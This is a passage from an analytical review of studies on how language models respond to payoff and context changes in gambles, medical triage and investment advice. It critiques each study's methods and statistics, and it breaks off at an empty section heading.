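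Another added instruction was to calculate the expected value before bidding. In the full game, 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids, even though the expected value is infinite. But the number of models at the limit rose from 15 to 22 in the repeated game and from 13 to 18 in the wealth test.

In the shortened game, calculating first left 25 models at the limit, as before, and the human cue alone improved only one. With both additions in the prompt, the cue improved 14 of the 28. Testing the additions only separately would have missed this effect. Perhaps reporting $21 on a separate line makes a model more likely to bid a different number, though apparently only when the cue is also present.

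Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. At temperature zero, tuning reduced the number of computationally rational patterns from 17 of 42 to 8, but most of the change was into the middle category. At temperature 0.7, the number of human-like patterns fell from three to one. Three pairs of models from one family provide only weak evidence about what tuning does.

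### How far the inference goes

The paper concludes that models can produce human-like decisions without human-like mechanisms. Huang and colleagues did not give their prompts to people, so they rely on earlier research for what counts as "human-like". They acknowledge this, and argue that they need only the expected direction of each change. But their conclusion also depends heavily on the thresholds, as the Bernoulli player shows. Some people would surely calculate the $21 too, especially if the prompt asked for only a number, and nobody knows how many would.

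"Mechanism" is also too strong a word for what this design can show. Every measurement is a bid, so the edits can show that a bid relies on the cut-off or the stated budget, but not whether the model calculated $21, remembered it from a textbook discussion of a famous puzzle, or arrived at it some other way. Huang and colleagues say their categories describe responses, and they list training data, instruction tuning and safety policies among the possible causes they could not separate.

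Two design choices limit how widely the counts apply. The final 28 models exclude those that couldn't calculate the game's expected value, such as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The counts therefore describe only models that can calculate it, which makes bids of exactly $21 more likely. The counts also come from a prompt about what the model itself would pay, and a model that would "pay" $10,000 for a game might still warn a client against it.

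### Stated odds and records of past results

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, avoided some of these problems by giving the same gambles to models and people. They used three pairs of options. One was the same as the client's choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000. The others were a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96, and a 10% chance of $7 against a 20% chance of $4. Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. The participants were 360 Americans and 20 models, six of which were intermediate training checkpoints from the open Olmo 3 family. Each model answered every version of each question 10 times.

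The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which are trained to work through problems step by step, chose much as a maximiser of expected value would. Across all versions of the questions, their choice rates had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximiser's. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Neither group closely resembled people, whose choice rates had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.42 with their choice rates.

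A low correlation here doesn't necessarily mean costly choices. The correlation combines three pairs whose expected values differ by 36 cents (the $100 and $96 pair), 10 cents (the $7 and $4 pair) and $500 (the client's pair). The maximiser always takes the better option, however narrow the gap, so someone who treats the first two pairs as ties looks irrational but gives up at most 36 cents of expected value per choice.

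This also conflicts somewhat with the St. Petersburg results, where nearly every model matched the game's expected value to the dollar once that value was finite, mostly without reasoning mode. The most likely explanation is the form of the answer. Asking for a price encourages a model to calculate, because the result can serve as the answer. Without that encouragement, a model choosing between A and B can fall back on habits such as favouring whichever option comes first.

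For a client, the most practical difference between conversational models, reasoning models and people is how much the order of the options affected their answers. Order strongly affected the conversational models, while the reasoning models gave nearly the same answers in either order. People were closer to the reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models were much more sensitive to "framing" as gains or losses, and were surprised that people were less so. The term is misleading here, because true framing describes one outcome in two ways. Losing $5,000 is a different outcome from winning $5,000, so this edit changes a payoff feature. Their consistency score is highest when a choice reverses as gains become losses. Someone who maximises expected value would reverse, and so would a typical person under prospect theory, though in the opposite direction, so both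 theories predict a high score for people. A low score can come from a model that ignores whether the amounts are wins or losses, or from one that prefers certainty in both cases, which may be sensible for an adviser.

Asking for an explanation also changed the models' choices. Most models moved closer to expected value when the prompt asked for a choice and one sentence of justification, but asking instead for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them back. Both requests moved Claude Haiku further from expected value. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, but two open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, changed noticeably when asked for a mathematical explanation.

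The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a conversational model writes the letter first, the explanation cannot influence it, so the effect must come from the request for an explanation. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order matters. They also did not ask people for every kind of explanation, so this result has no human comparison.

The final edit replaced the stated odds with a record of 20 or 100 past results. Instead of "80% chance of $5,000", the prompt gave a list in which most entries were $5,000 and the rest were zero. All seven commercial models moved away from expected value and towards the human pattern. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Open reasoning models also shifted a good deal. People did the opposite, following expected value more closely when they saw a record.

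The lists were short compared with what these models can read, and many models did better with 100 results than with 20, so length was probably not the obstacle. However, a record changes the payoff information as well as its form, because Ge and colleagues drew the results at random. With 20 draws, the average for the 33% chance of $100 typically differs from its true value of $33 by about $10, far more than the 36-cent difference between the options. Many of the records must have favoured the option with the lower true expected value, so a model that chose differently after seeing one might have been reading it correctly.

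To measure sensitivity to payoffs more directly, Ge and colleagues fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to the choices. One parameter, a slope like τ in the log-odds formula, measures how sharply choices follow the difference in value between the options. For stated gains, the slope was at least 815 for the three commercial reasoning models, at most 221 for the four conversational ones and 96 for people. The other parameters are much less reliable, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine them. For example, GPT-5.1's estimated curvature of 0.87 falls outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the estimates as precise.

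They attribute the split between the groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls in the conversational group, while the version trained for mathematics falls in the reasoning group. The same holds for the paired versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. But models with this training also tend to work through a problem before they answer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The Olmo pair also complicates the explanation, because its developers built the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. It had therefore already received some of that training and still ended up in the conversational group.

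## Changing the wording and setting while the payoffs stay fixed

The 62-year-old client could describe her gamble as "an 80% chance of $5,000 and otherwise nothing" or as "a 20% chance of nothing and otherwise $5,000". The amounts and odds are the same, so an adviser who relies only on payoff features will give the same advice both times. This makes the prediction for a context edit simpler than the predictions for payoff edits. If a researcher writes two prompts that have identical payoffs and differ in one context feature, any consistent difference in the answers means that the model relies on that feature. It is hard to make sure that the prompts differ in only one way.

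### Controls for a context edit

The client's two descriptions fail this test because they differ in the order of the outcomes as well as in whether they emphasise winning or getting nothing. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs another version that changes only the order, such as "nothing, except for an 80% chance of $5,000". The sure sum and the gamble should also swap places in half of the prompts, because order alone strongly affected the conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested.

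The next control is a neutral paraphrase, such as replacing "otherwise nothing" with "or else nothing", which changes the words but not the emphasis. If this shifts the log-odds as much as switching the emphasis from winning to losing does, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and the experiment is not evidence that emphasis has an effect of its own.

Researchers also need to sample the unedited prompt repeatedly, to show how many of the changes are noise. They should report both the share of answers that changed and the net shift, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If an edit moves the advice toward the gamble for ten of 100 clients and away from it for ten others, the average doesn't change, although a fifth of the clients got different advice.

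Each version also needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stay consistent with it. *Same Facts, Different Updates* tested this with a medical allocation task. Models received a scenario, then the same scenario with one extra sentence, either with or without their previous response included. Their behavior differed between the two set-ups.

The last and hardest control is checking that the edit carries no information about risk. A client who writes "I keep thinking about the 20% chance of nothing" has changed no payoff, but she has revealed something about how she would take a loss, and a good adviser should respond to that. Statistics can't settle whether an edit is informative, so researchers have to ask people. They can have reviewers compare the two versions, or give both to experts and see whether their advice changes.

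### The same odds as success or failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied most of these controls to high-stakes questions. They wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, someone is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions, whereas Ge and colleagues changed the payoffs by turning wins into losses.

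Every scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at temperature zero and scored the risk of the action from 1 to 5. Three people then rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which model or wording had produced them.

| Measure | Effect of loss wording |
|---|---|
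| Recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) | Different in 32.4% of pairs |
| Reversal between yes and no | 0.63% of pairs |
| Risk score from the model | 0.285 points higher |
| Risk conveyed by the reply, rated by people | 0.27 points higher |
| Directiveness of the reply, rated by people | 0.32 points higher |
| Certainty of the reply, rated by people | 0.08 points higher, which could be chance |

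The advice changed as well as its tone. Of the 2,153 changes in recommendation, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts, both towards caution, make up 92% of the changes.

Counting only reversals understates how much the models' answers shift. With three possible answers, a small push moves a model to the neighbouring answer, and only a large push moves it from "yes" to "no". If the prompt had allowed only "yes" and "no", some of the smaller moves would have been reversals, though nobody knows how many. The smaller moves also matter to the person asking, since "no" is quite different advice from "it depends".

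GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive model, with changes in 63% of pairs, compared with 22% to 33% for the other six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never switched between yes and no. The effect on the risk score was largest when success was unlikely. It was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 points when it was 80%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the controls on 32 of the scenarios with three models. Recommendations changed in 34.2% of pairs with conversational prompts and 36.8% with the original templates, so the style of the prompt made little difference. Even at temperature zero, identical prompts gave different recommendations in 7.1% of comparisons. Gain and loss versions differed in 34.3%, so noise explains only about a fifth of that disagreement.

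They also tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in every prompt ("60% that it will, 40% that it will not") cut the changes to 6.7%. This is a less impressive finding about models because it makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the 6.7% is just noise between repeats. It is still a good fix for developers who can rewrite users' questions before they reach the model. The other remedy kept the original wording and told the models to ignore whether it was positive or negative. The recommendation still changed in 22.8% of pairs, so the models were still relying on the wording.

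The information check is the weakest part of the study. Two reviewers confirmed that the paired prompts had complementary probabilities and the same facts. But people often mention the outcome that worries them, so a user who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be expressing doubt. A more cautious answer to that user isn't obviously a mistake. The startup prompt leaves plenty of room for such guesses because it omits the possible return and how much of the $8,000 could be lost. Attributing the probability to a neutral source, such as a prospectus, would make the wording less informative about the user.

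People show a large effect of this kind in a related task. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, 72% of one group chose a programme described as saving 200 of 600 people for certain. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. This 50-point gap comes from a choice between a sure result and a gamble, so it can't be compared directly with the 32.4%. Zhang and colleagues had people rate the models' replies, but did not ask those people to give advice on the same scenarios.

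### Tone, typing errors and gender in patients' messages

Medicine allows a better comparison between models and people, because doctors can answer the same questions as the models. Advice to manage a symptom at home is often a risky recommendation, since it saves a visit but can lead to a much worse outcome if the symptom is serious.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied such advice in *The Medium is the Message*. They took cancer patients' questions and posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and removed cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They then made nine edits to each message and asked GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a test or referral. All four models are now old. For six of the edits, the table shows how much the recommendations shifted from those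 for the original messages, in percentage points.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

All of these shifts except the 0.3 were statistically significant, but they did not all make the advice riskier. On the question of managing at home, colourful language moved the models towards less care by 6.5 points. Typing errors also changed the advice, but they moved it towards less care by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. After extra spaces were inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men, and MIT News reports that the edits led the models to wrongly advise a higher percentage of women not to seek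 care.

Making the messages more colourful had the largest effect, a 12.9-point shift, but this edit is also the most likely to carry medical information. A small language model did the rewriting, and in a companion study that used the same kind of edit, the instruction called for words such as "really" and "very". A patient who is "very tired" may well be sicker than one who is "tired", so part of the shift could be a reasonable response. Uncertain language has a similar problem, because a patient who "maybe" has chest pain has reported something different from one who has it. Extra spaces can't describe a symptom, so the smaller 6.4-point shift they caused in advice on managing at home is better evidence of reliance on an irrelevant feature.

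*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the companion study, gave the edited messages to 36 medical students and four models. It concluded that the models were more sensitive to changes in gender and tone, while the students were more sensitive to changes in format, such as replacing the original case with a summary. The evidence on gender and tone is weaker than it sounds because of how the study measured stability. It used mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the edited one. Mutual information can't be high when the answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommended it for 2% of patients and gave the same answers after every edit would score only 0.14 bits, whereas an equally consistent person who recommended it for half of them would score 1 bit.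 The students' higher scores may therefore reflect more varied answers rather than more stable ones.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct measure and more experienced people. Ten physicians, with 12 years of experience on average, answered the three questions, and their majority answer for each original message was counted as correct. GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more often than the average physician (90.5%). When the messages used colourful language, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B.

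The researchers then checked whether the edits had changed the medical facts by keeping only the cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the edit. In these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the five models' accuracy fell by 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) to 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

The 0.8 is a poor estimate of how much such edits affect physicians. The researchers kept only cases in which at least two of the three physicians who read each version gave the original answer, so the average could hardly change. The selection is more useful for checking whether an edit changed relevant information. When physicians don't change their recommendation, the edit probably changed little that should affect it, and a model that does change its recommendation is relying on something else. The researchers note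 that the check is imperfect because two messages can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent.

In *The Medium is the Message*, the edits tended to make models recommend less care, whereas in *Sense and Sensitivity* they made models recommend even more unnecessary care. These results are compatible because the models differ, and an edit that makes answers less stable can lead to both too little and too much care. A developer therefore can't correct for tone simply by making a model more cautious.

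### Irrelevant images

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) used an investment game adapted from experiments with people, with photographs like one of a crying basketball player. A patient's tone may carry some information about the patient, but such a photograph carries none about a stock whose possible payoffs are already in the prompt.

Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. A good stock pays $10 with a probability of 75%, a bad one with a probability of 25%, and the model has to work out which kind it has. Each round went as follows:

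1. The model saw an image and described the events or memories it brought to mind.
2. It chose the stock or the bond.
3. It learned what the stock had paid.
4. It stated the probability that the stock was good, and its confidence in that estimate.

Each model played 100 games, and each game lasted six rounds with the same stock. Ten volunteers had rated each of the 691 images from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The instructions told the models that the images had nothing to do with the investment.

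The game has a correct answer for the probability, which is what makes the design useful. If the stock has paid $10 in k of n rounds, Bayes' rule gives

P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

so the probability starts at 50%, rises to 75% after one payment of $10 and reaches 90% after two. Call this probability p. The chance that the stock pays $10 in the next round is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), and its expected payoff works out to 10p − 5 dollars. That beats the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore buy the stock after two payments of $10 in a row, but not after one.

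The models' stated probabilities stayed close to the Bayesian ones whatever the image, but their choices changed with it. They chose the stock in just under 40% of rounds after the most negative images and in about 52% after the most positive. The paper's headline figure of 16.8 percentage points comes from a regression that controls for earlier choices, beliefs and earnings. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by rating, found that each step up raised the share of rounds in which the models chose the stock by 1.68 points, and multiplied by ten. Since the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, the slope implies a difference of about 15 points between them. The effect on the stated probability was 0.03 points per step, indistinguishable from zero.

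Part of this contrast comes from the timing of the questions. The models made their choice right after seeing the image, but gave their probability estimate only after seeing a new payoff. When Zheng moved the probability question to just after the image, the images had a small but significant effect on the stated probabilities too.

The paper's title also conflates two separate problems. The models bought the stock in 46% of rounds, far more often than their own stated probabilities justified. A large gap remained when Zheng removed the images, so images can't have caused that remaining gap. A simpler explanation is that the models didn't work out the 0.8 cut-off and bought the stock whenever it looked fairly promising. The images had an additional effect, which was larger when a model reported low confidence and smaller in the GPT-5 family.

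Zheng attributes the effect to associative retrieval, in which a cheerful image leads the model to retrieve cheerful memories, and these make it more likely to choose the risky option given the same belief. The best evidence is the text the models wrote about each image. When two responses to the same image differed, the more positive one tended to precede a choice of the stock. Once a regression included the sentiment of this text, the image's rating no longer had a significant effect.

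This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Zheng measured the sentiment of the recalled text but did not control it, so another factor, such as the state of the game, could have affected both the text and the choice. For negative images, the sentiment of the text had no significant effect. Even if the text causes the choice, the model may not have retrieved anything relevant to investing, because positive words earlier in a conversation could make a positive-sounding answer more likely. A counterfactual edit could separate the effect of the image from that of the text. The experimenter would keep the image, replace the model's description with one written for a different image, and see whether the choice follows the image or the new description.

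Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented news or restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the copy trained on negative news. The figures for restaurant reviews were 51% and 42%. The effect of restaurant reviews is striking, but training changes a whole model, including its general tendency towards optimistic language, so these results don't isolate retrieval as the cause either. The financial comparison is also flawed because the model trained on negative news went through its examples more times.

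### An executive's plan

Some context features are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a photograph. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more money into a failing project because of what has already been invested in it. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini advised a financial vice-president who had invested $10 million in one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the division had done well or badly, and he planned to put another $20 million into either the same division or the other one. Each of the four combinations appeared in 500 of the 2,000 scenarios.

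| Results so far | Vice-president's plan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Same division | 0% |
| Bad | Other division | 12.6% |

After good results, changing the vice-president's plan moved the support rate by 80 points, so o4-mini clearly relied on what he proposed. How it used the proposal is unclear because the paper uses "support" in two senses. If the word means agreement with the plan, o4-mini usually supported leaving a successful division and opposed leaving a failing one, which would be strange advice. If it means favouring more money for the original division, o4-mini wanted to fund a successful division mostly when the vice-president wanted to leave it, so it tended to contradict him.

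The effect of past results is even harder to interpret. Five years of earnings are evidence about future earnings, so they are closer to a payoff feature than a context feature, and a good adviser should rely on them. The prompts with bad results also mentioned that senior management was watching the decision closely, so the comparison can't separate the effect of bad results from the effect of scrutiny.

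When o4-mini had made the first investment itself, it showed no sign of escalation. It gave the original division an average of $14.4 million of the $20 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. By contrast, people in the experiment this one was modelled on committed the most money when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly.

A longer role-play seemed to change this. Playing an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, o4-mini gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the prompt also gave the executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce, and a child's tuition to pay for. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split of the budget rather than with a matched prompt that left out one of these details, so the experiment can't show which detail mattered. The stock options also changed the executive's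 own payoffs.

### An assigned personality

Developers can also change the character that a model plays. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) told GPT-4o to answer as someone "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" and asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of a gamble. Other prompts covered four more traits, including openness to experience, and varied the strength of each trait. An adjective like "irresponsible" implies an attitude to risk, so the model can reasonably change its answer, but the change should match how people with that trait take risks.

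Without a personality description, the amount GPT-4o requested for each gamble was almost exactly the gamble's expected value. The researchers then fitted prospect theory to its answers under each personality description. Higher openness went with a higher exponent for gains (correlation 0.63) and for losses (0.44), which means more risk-taking with gains and less with losses. The researchers call openness the most influential trait, but loss aversion correlated more strongly with agreeableness (−0.68) than with openness (−0.55).

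Openness is also linked to risk-taking in people. In a meta-analysis the paper cites, openness explained 22% of the differences in people's willingness to take risks, a correlation of about 0.47. The human and GPT-4o figures are not directly comparable, since the prompts pushed GPT-4o to extremes that few people reach.

A high correlation can also accompany a small change in advice. Each step in openness raised GPT-4o's exponent for gains by 0.039, or about 0.3 across the nine-point scale. An adviser with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 1 who used the probabilities as given would value the 62-year-old client's gamble at about $3,640 instead of $4,000. That is still more than the sure $3,500, so the recommendation would not change. No personality prompt made GPT-4o prefer a gamble on gains to the gamble's expected value in cash.

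In GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, the relationship was reversed, with each step in openness lowering the exponent by 0.096. But when the prompt kept the same adjectives and only made them stronger, GPT-4-Turbo took more risk as openness rose, much as people do. This pattern did not hold when the prompt replaced the adjectives with their opposites, such as "socially conservative" with "socially progressive". GPT-4-Turbo therefore seems to have relied on particular adjectives rather than on openness as a general trait. Each of these prompts changed a whole list of adjectives at once, so finding out which ones mattered would require changing one at a time.

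## Statistical models of advice given to many clients

Real clients tell an adviser several things at once. The 62-year-old might mention her income, her mortgage and her plan to stop work at 67 as well as her attitude to risk. Editing these facts one at a time shows how each affects her advice, but the same edit might affect a 30-year-old's advice differently. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten traits with four levels each make more than a million possible clients. Researchers take a sample of possible clients, collect the language model's advice to each, and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, that predicts the advice from the clients' traits. The surrogate shows how much each trait contributes to its predictions. If it predicts well, those contributions are evidence of what the language model relies on.

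### Building a surrogate

Ross and Lo used this method on investment advice from GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model). It has five steps:

1. Generate 1,000 synthetic clients who differ in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other traits.
2. Ask each model to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, in percentages that add up to 100.
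3. Group the products into seven asset classes and, for each class, fit a surrogate that predicts the percentage from the client's traits.
4. Work out each trait's share of the surrogate's predictive power, so that the shares add up to 100%.
5. Combine the shares into one number that measures how concentrated they are.

The first step allows a causal reading. Among real clients, older people tend to be richer, so it would be hard to separate the effects of age and wealth with a surrogate. Ross and Lo used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each trait's range into intervals, draws evenly from them, and combines the traits at random. No two of the five numerical traits had a correlation above 0.07. A trait that predicts the advice therefore probably influences it, much as if the researchers had edited that trait in hundreds of profiles. However, the sample can include very unusual people,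 such as a 25-year-old with $8 million in savings.

For the third step, they tried two kinds of surrogate and kept whichever better predicted the advice to clients left out of the fitting. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the clients by their traits, such as whether they are conservative, until the clients in each group have received similar advice. In the forest, a trait's importance is the total amount by which its splits reduce the variance of the advice within groups. The other was ridge regression, which predicts the advice from a weighted sum of the traits, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. In the regression, a trait's importance is the absolute size of its weight when all the traits are on a common scale.

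If the importance shares are s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_k, the concentration index is

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, can also measure how concentrated importance is among traits. It equals 1 when a single trait has all the importance and 1/k when k traits have equal shares.

For the percentage that GPT-4o put into equities (company shares), risk tolerance had 88.2% of the importance. The square of that share, 0.882² = 0.778, makes up almost all of the index of 0.780. The remainder is so small that, even allowing for rounding, no other trait can have had more than about 6% of the importance. The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's equity percentages, so this is a fairly reliable description of how GPT-4o treated these clients.

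GPT-5.4 relied less on risk tolerance, which had a 55.3% share of the importance for equities. That share alone contributes 0.306 to the index. The other traits can add at most 0.2, and only if one of them has all the remaining importance.

| Asset class | Most important trait | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with web search | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | Risk tolerance | 88.2% | 80.8% | 55.3% | 51.1% |
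| Bonds | Risk tolerance | 74.4% | 75.0% | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance (GPT-4o), liquid assets (GPT-5.4) | 82.4% | 42.1% | 29.8% | 47.7% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Has an education goal | 83.8% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 61.4% |
| Real estate | Risk tolerance | 51.6% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 40.8% |

Ross and Lo call the dominance of one or two traits "heuristic collapse". A high index isn't always a fault, as the row for tax-advantaged accounts shows. The menu products that fit this class are a college savings plan and a health savings account. An adviser who recommended the college plan to clients with an education goal and to nobody else would have a very high index and would be right. The index measures only how concentrated the reliance is, so someone still has to judge whether it falls on the right trait.

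A model can also rely on more traits and yet tailor its advice less. GPT-5.4 took more traits into account than GPT-4o, which sorted its clients sharply by one trait, but GPT-5.4 moved less money in response. The similarity scores that Ross and Lo report imply that any two clients of GPT-4o had, on average, roughly 41% of their money in the same products, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.4.

Web search affected the models unevenly. They almost never searched when searching was optional, so the comparison comes from prompts that required it. Searching roughly halved the importance of risk tolerance for GPT-4o's cash allocation but hardly changed it for bonds. For GPT-5.4 Mini's equities, risk tolerance's share rose from 53.5% to 62.5%. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. Ross and Lo write that it raised GPT-4o's concentration index for equities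 by 16%, but this appears to be a slip, because a top share of 80.8% limits the index to at most 0.69, below the original 0.78.

### What an importance share depends on

Importance shares describe a model's advice to a particular set of clients. Suppose an adviser follows a fixed rule: the recommended stock percentage rises by 15 points with each level of risk tolerance, on a four-level scale, and falls by half a point with each year of age. A random forest that fitted this rule perfectly would give each trait an importance share roughly equal to its share of the variance in the recommendations. The table shows these shares for clients whose ages are spaced five years apart.

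| Clients in the sample | Surrogate | Risk tolerance | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels, ages 25 to 75 | Random forest | 82% | 18% |
| All four levels, ages 25 to 45 | Random forest | 96% | 4% |
| Middle two levels, ages 25 to 75 | Random forest | 47% | 53% |
| All four levels, ages 25 to 75 | Ridge regression | 68% | 32% |

The adviser uses the same rule in every row. Narrowing the range of ages makes age look almost irrelevant, and leaving out the most and least cautious clients makes age look more important than risk tolerance. Ross and Lo's sample was balanced across four levels of risk tolerance, from "conservative" to "aggressive". With the same language model, a bank whose clients nearly all call themselves moderate would find a lower share for risk tolerance.

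Only the surrogate differs in the last row. Ridge regression gives a less concentrated rule because it measures the size of each effect, while a random forest measures variance, which grows with the square of the size. Ross and Lo chose the better-fitting surrogate separately each time, so some of the gap between GPT-4o's 88.2% and GPT-5.4's 55.3% could come from using different formulas.

Correlated traits also make feature importance harder to interpret, because when two features carry the same information, a surrogate may attribute importance to either one. The savings rate, for example, presumably depends on income. Liquid assets and the savings rate are among the most important features for some asset classes, but the published table of correlations omits both.

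Ross and Lo warn that importance shares are unreliable when the surrogate predicts poorly. If much of the variation in the advice is random, a forest will still make splits that seem to reduce it, which assigns importance to traits that had no influence and lowers the concentration index. When the models used web search, the surrogates' accuracy fell along with concentration in most asset classes. Ross and Lo take this to mean that the models drew on a broader set of client characteristics, but noisier advice would produce much the same pattern. Asking the models about each client several times would help distinguish these explanations.

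The shares also add up to 100% however little the advice varies. If a model recommended between 49% and 51% stocks to every client, a surrogate might still assign 88% of the importance to risk tolerance, so it helps to report the effect in percentage points next to the share. Both the share and the effect are averages over a population, whereas Shapley values, covered in a later section, divide up the credit for a single client's advice.

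### Should advice follow stated risk tolerance?

In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable. Ross and Lo say that Fieberg and colleagues found the same dependence on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory.

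The theory does support that view in its simplest form. It recommends putting the following share of a client's wealth into stocks:

share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the expected return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset, σ² is the variance of stock returns, and γ is the client's aversion to risk. If stocks return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a standard deviation of 18%, a client with γ = 2 should hold 77% in stocks and one with γ = 4 should hold 39%. Risk aversion is the only client characteristic in the formula, so an adviser who applied it exactly would have a concentration index of 1.

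But the formula leaves out wages. A client of 30 can expect decades of pay, which for most people is steadier than the stock market, and can make up losses from later earnings. A client of 62 can rely on future pay much less. Under versions of the theory that include wages, people should therefore usually hold less in stocks as they approach retirement, and age should matter even between two clients who feel the same about risk. Ross and Lo also appeal to the suitability standards, under which a client's capacity for risk counts as well as willingness to take it.

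Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the studies. Fieberg and colleagues' profiles differed in risk preference, home country, sustainability preference, gender and investment experience. None of these measures how much a client can afford to lose, so the study could hardly show whether a model neglects capacity for risk. *One Advisor for the Whole World* compared leading models across 21 countries and did include household finances. It found that the models did not account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it, which supports Ross and Lo's complaint with a different set of prompts.

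Human advisers often measure risk tolerance with a questionnaire. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave models a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab. Two of its questions concern the investor's time horizon and five concern risk, such as how the investor would react to a loss. The models answered as if they were the investor, so the results show more about how they picture a type of investor than about how they would advise one. Each model took the questionnaire 100 times per persona. The table gives average risk scores, where higher scores mean more risk tolerance.

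| First line of the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse / risk-seeking | 11.4 / 39.0 | 9.7 / 34.0 | 9.0 / 38.5 |
| Below-average / above-average wealth | 13.2 / 29.6 | 8.1 / 31.0 | 7.1 / 30.8 |
| No / professional investing experience | 9.6 / 26.8 | 9.0 / 26.0 | 5.2 / 24.1 |
| In their 20s / in their 50s | 29.9 / 19.9 | 24.1 / 21.1 | 23.3 / 15.2 |

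All three models are now old. Wealth changed their scores by 16 to 24 points, whereas financial resources contributed very little to GPT-4o's equity advice in Ross and Lo's study. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cho and colleagues gave only one fact about the investor at a time. When a prompt states only that an investor is wealthy, the model has to infer her risk tolerance, and it infers a high one. If the profile states her risk tolerance, the model doesn't have to infer it from her wealth. If this explanation is right, deleting the risk-tolerance line from Ross and Lo's profiles would make wealth affect the advice much more. Experience affects the scores partly because the questionnaire asks directly about investment knowledge and past investments.

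### When the same person gives a different answer

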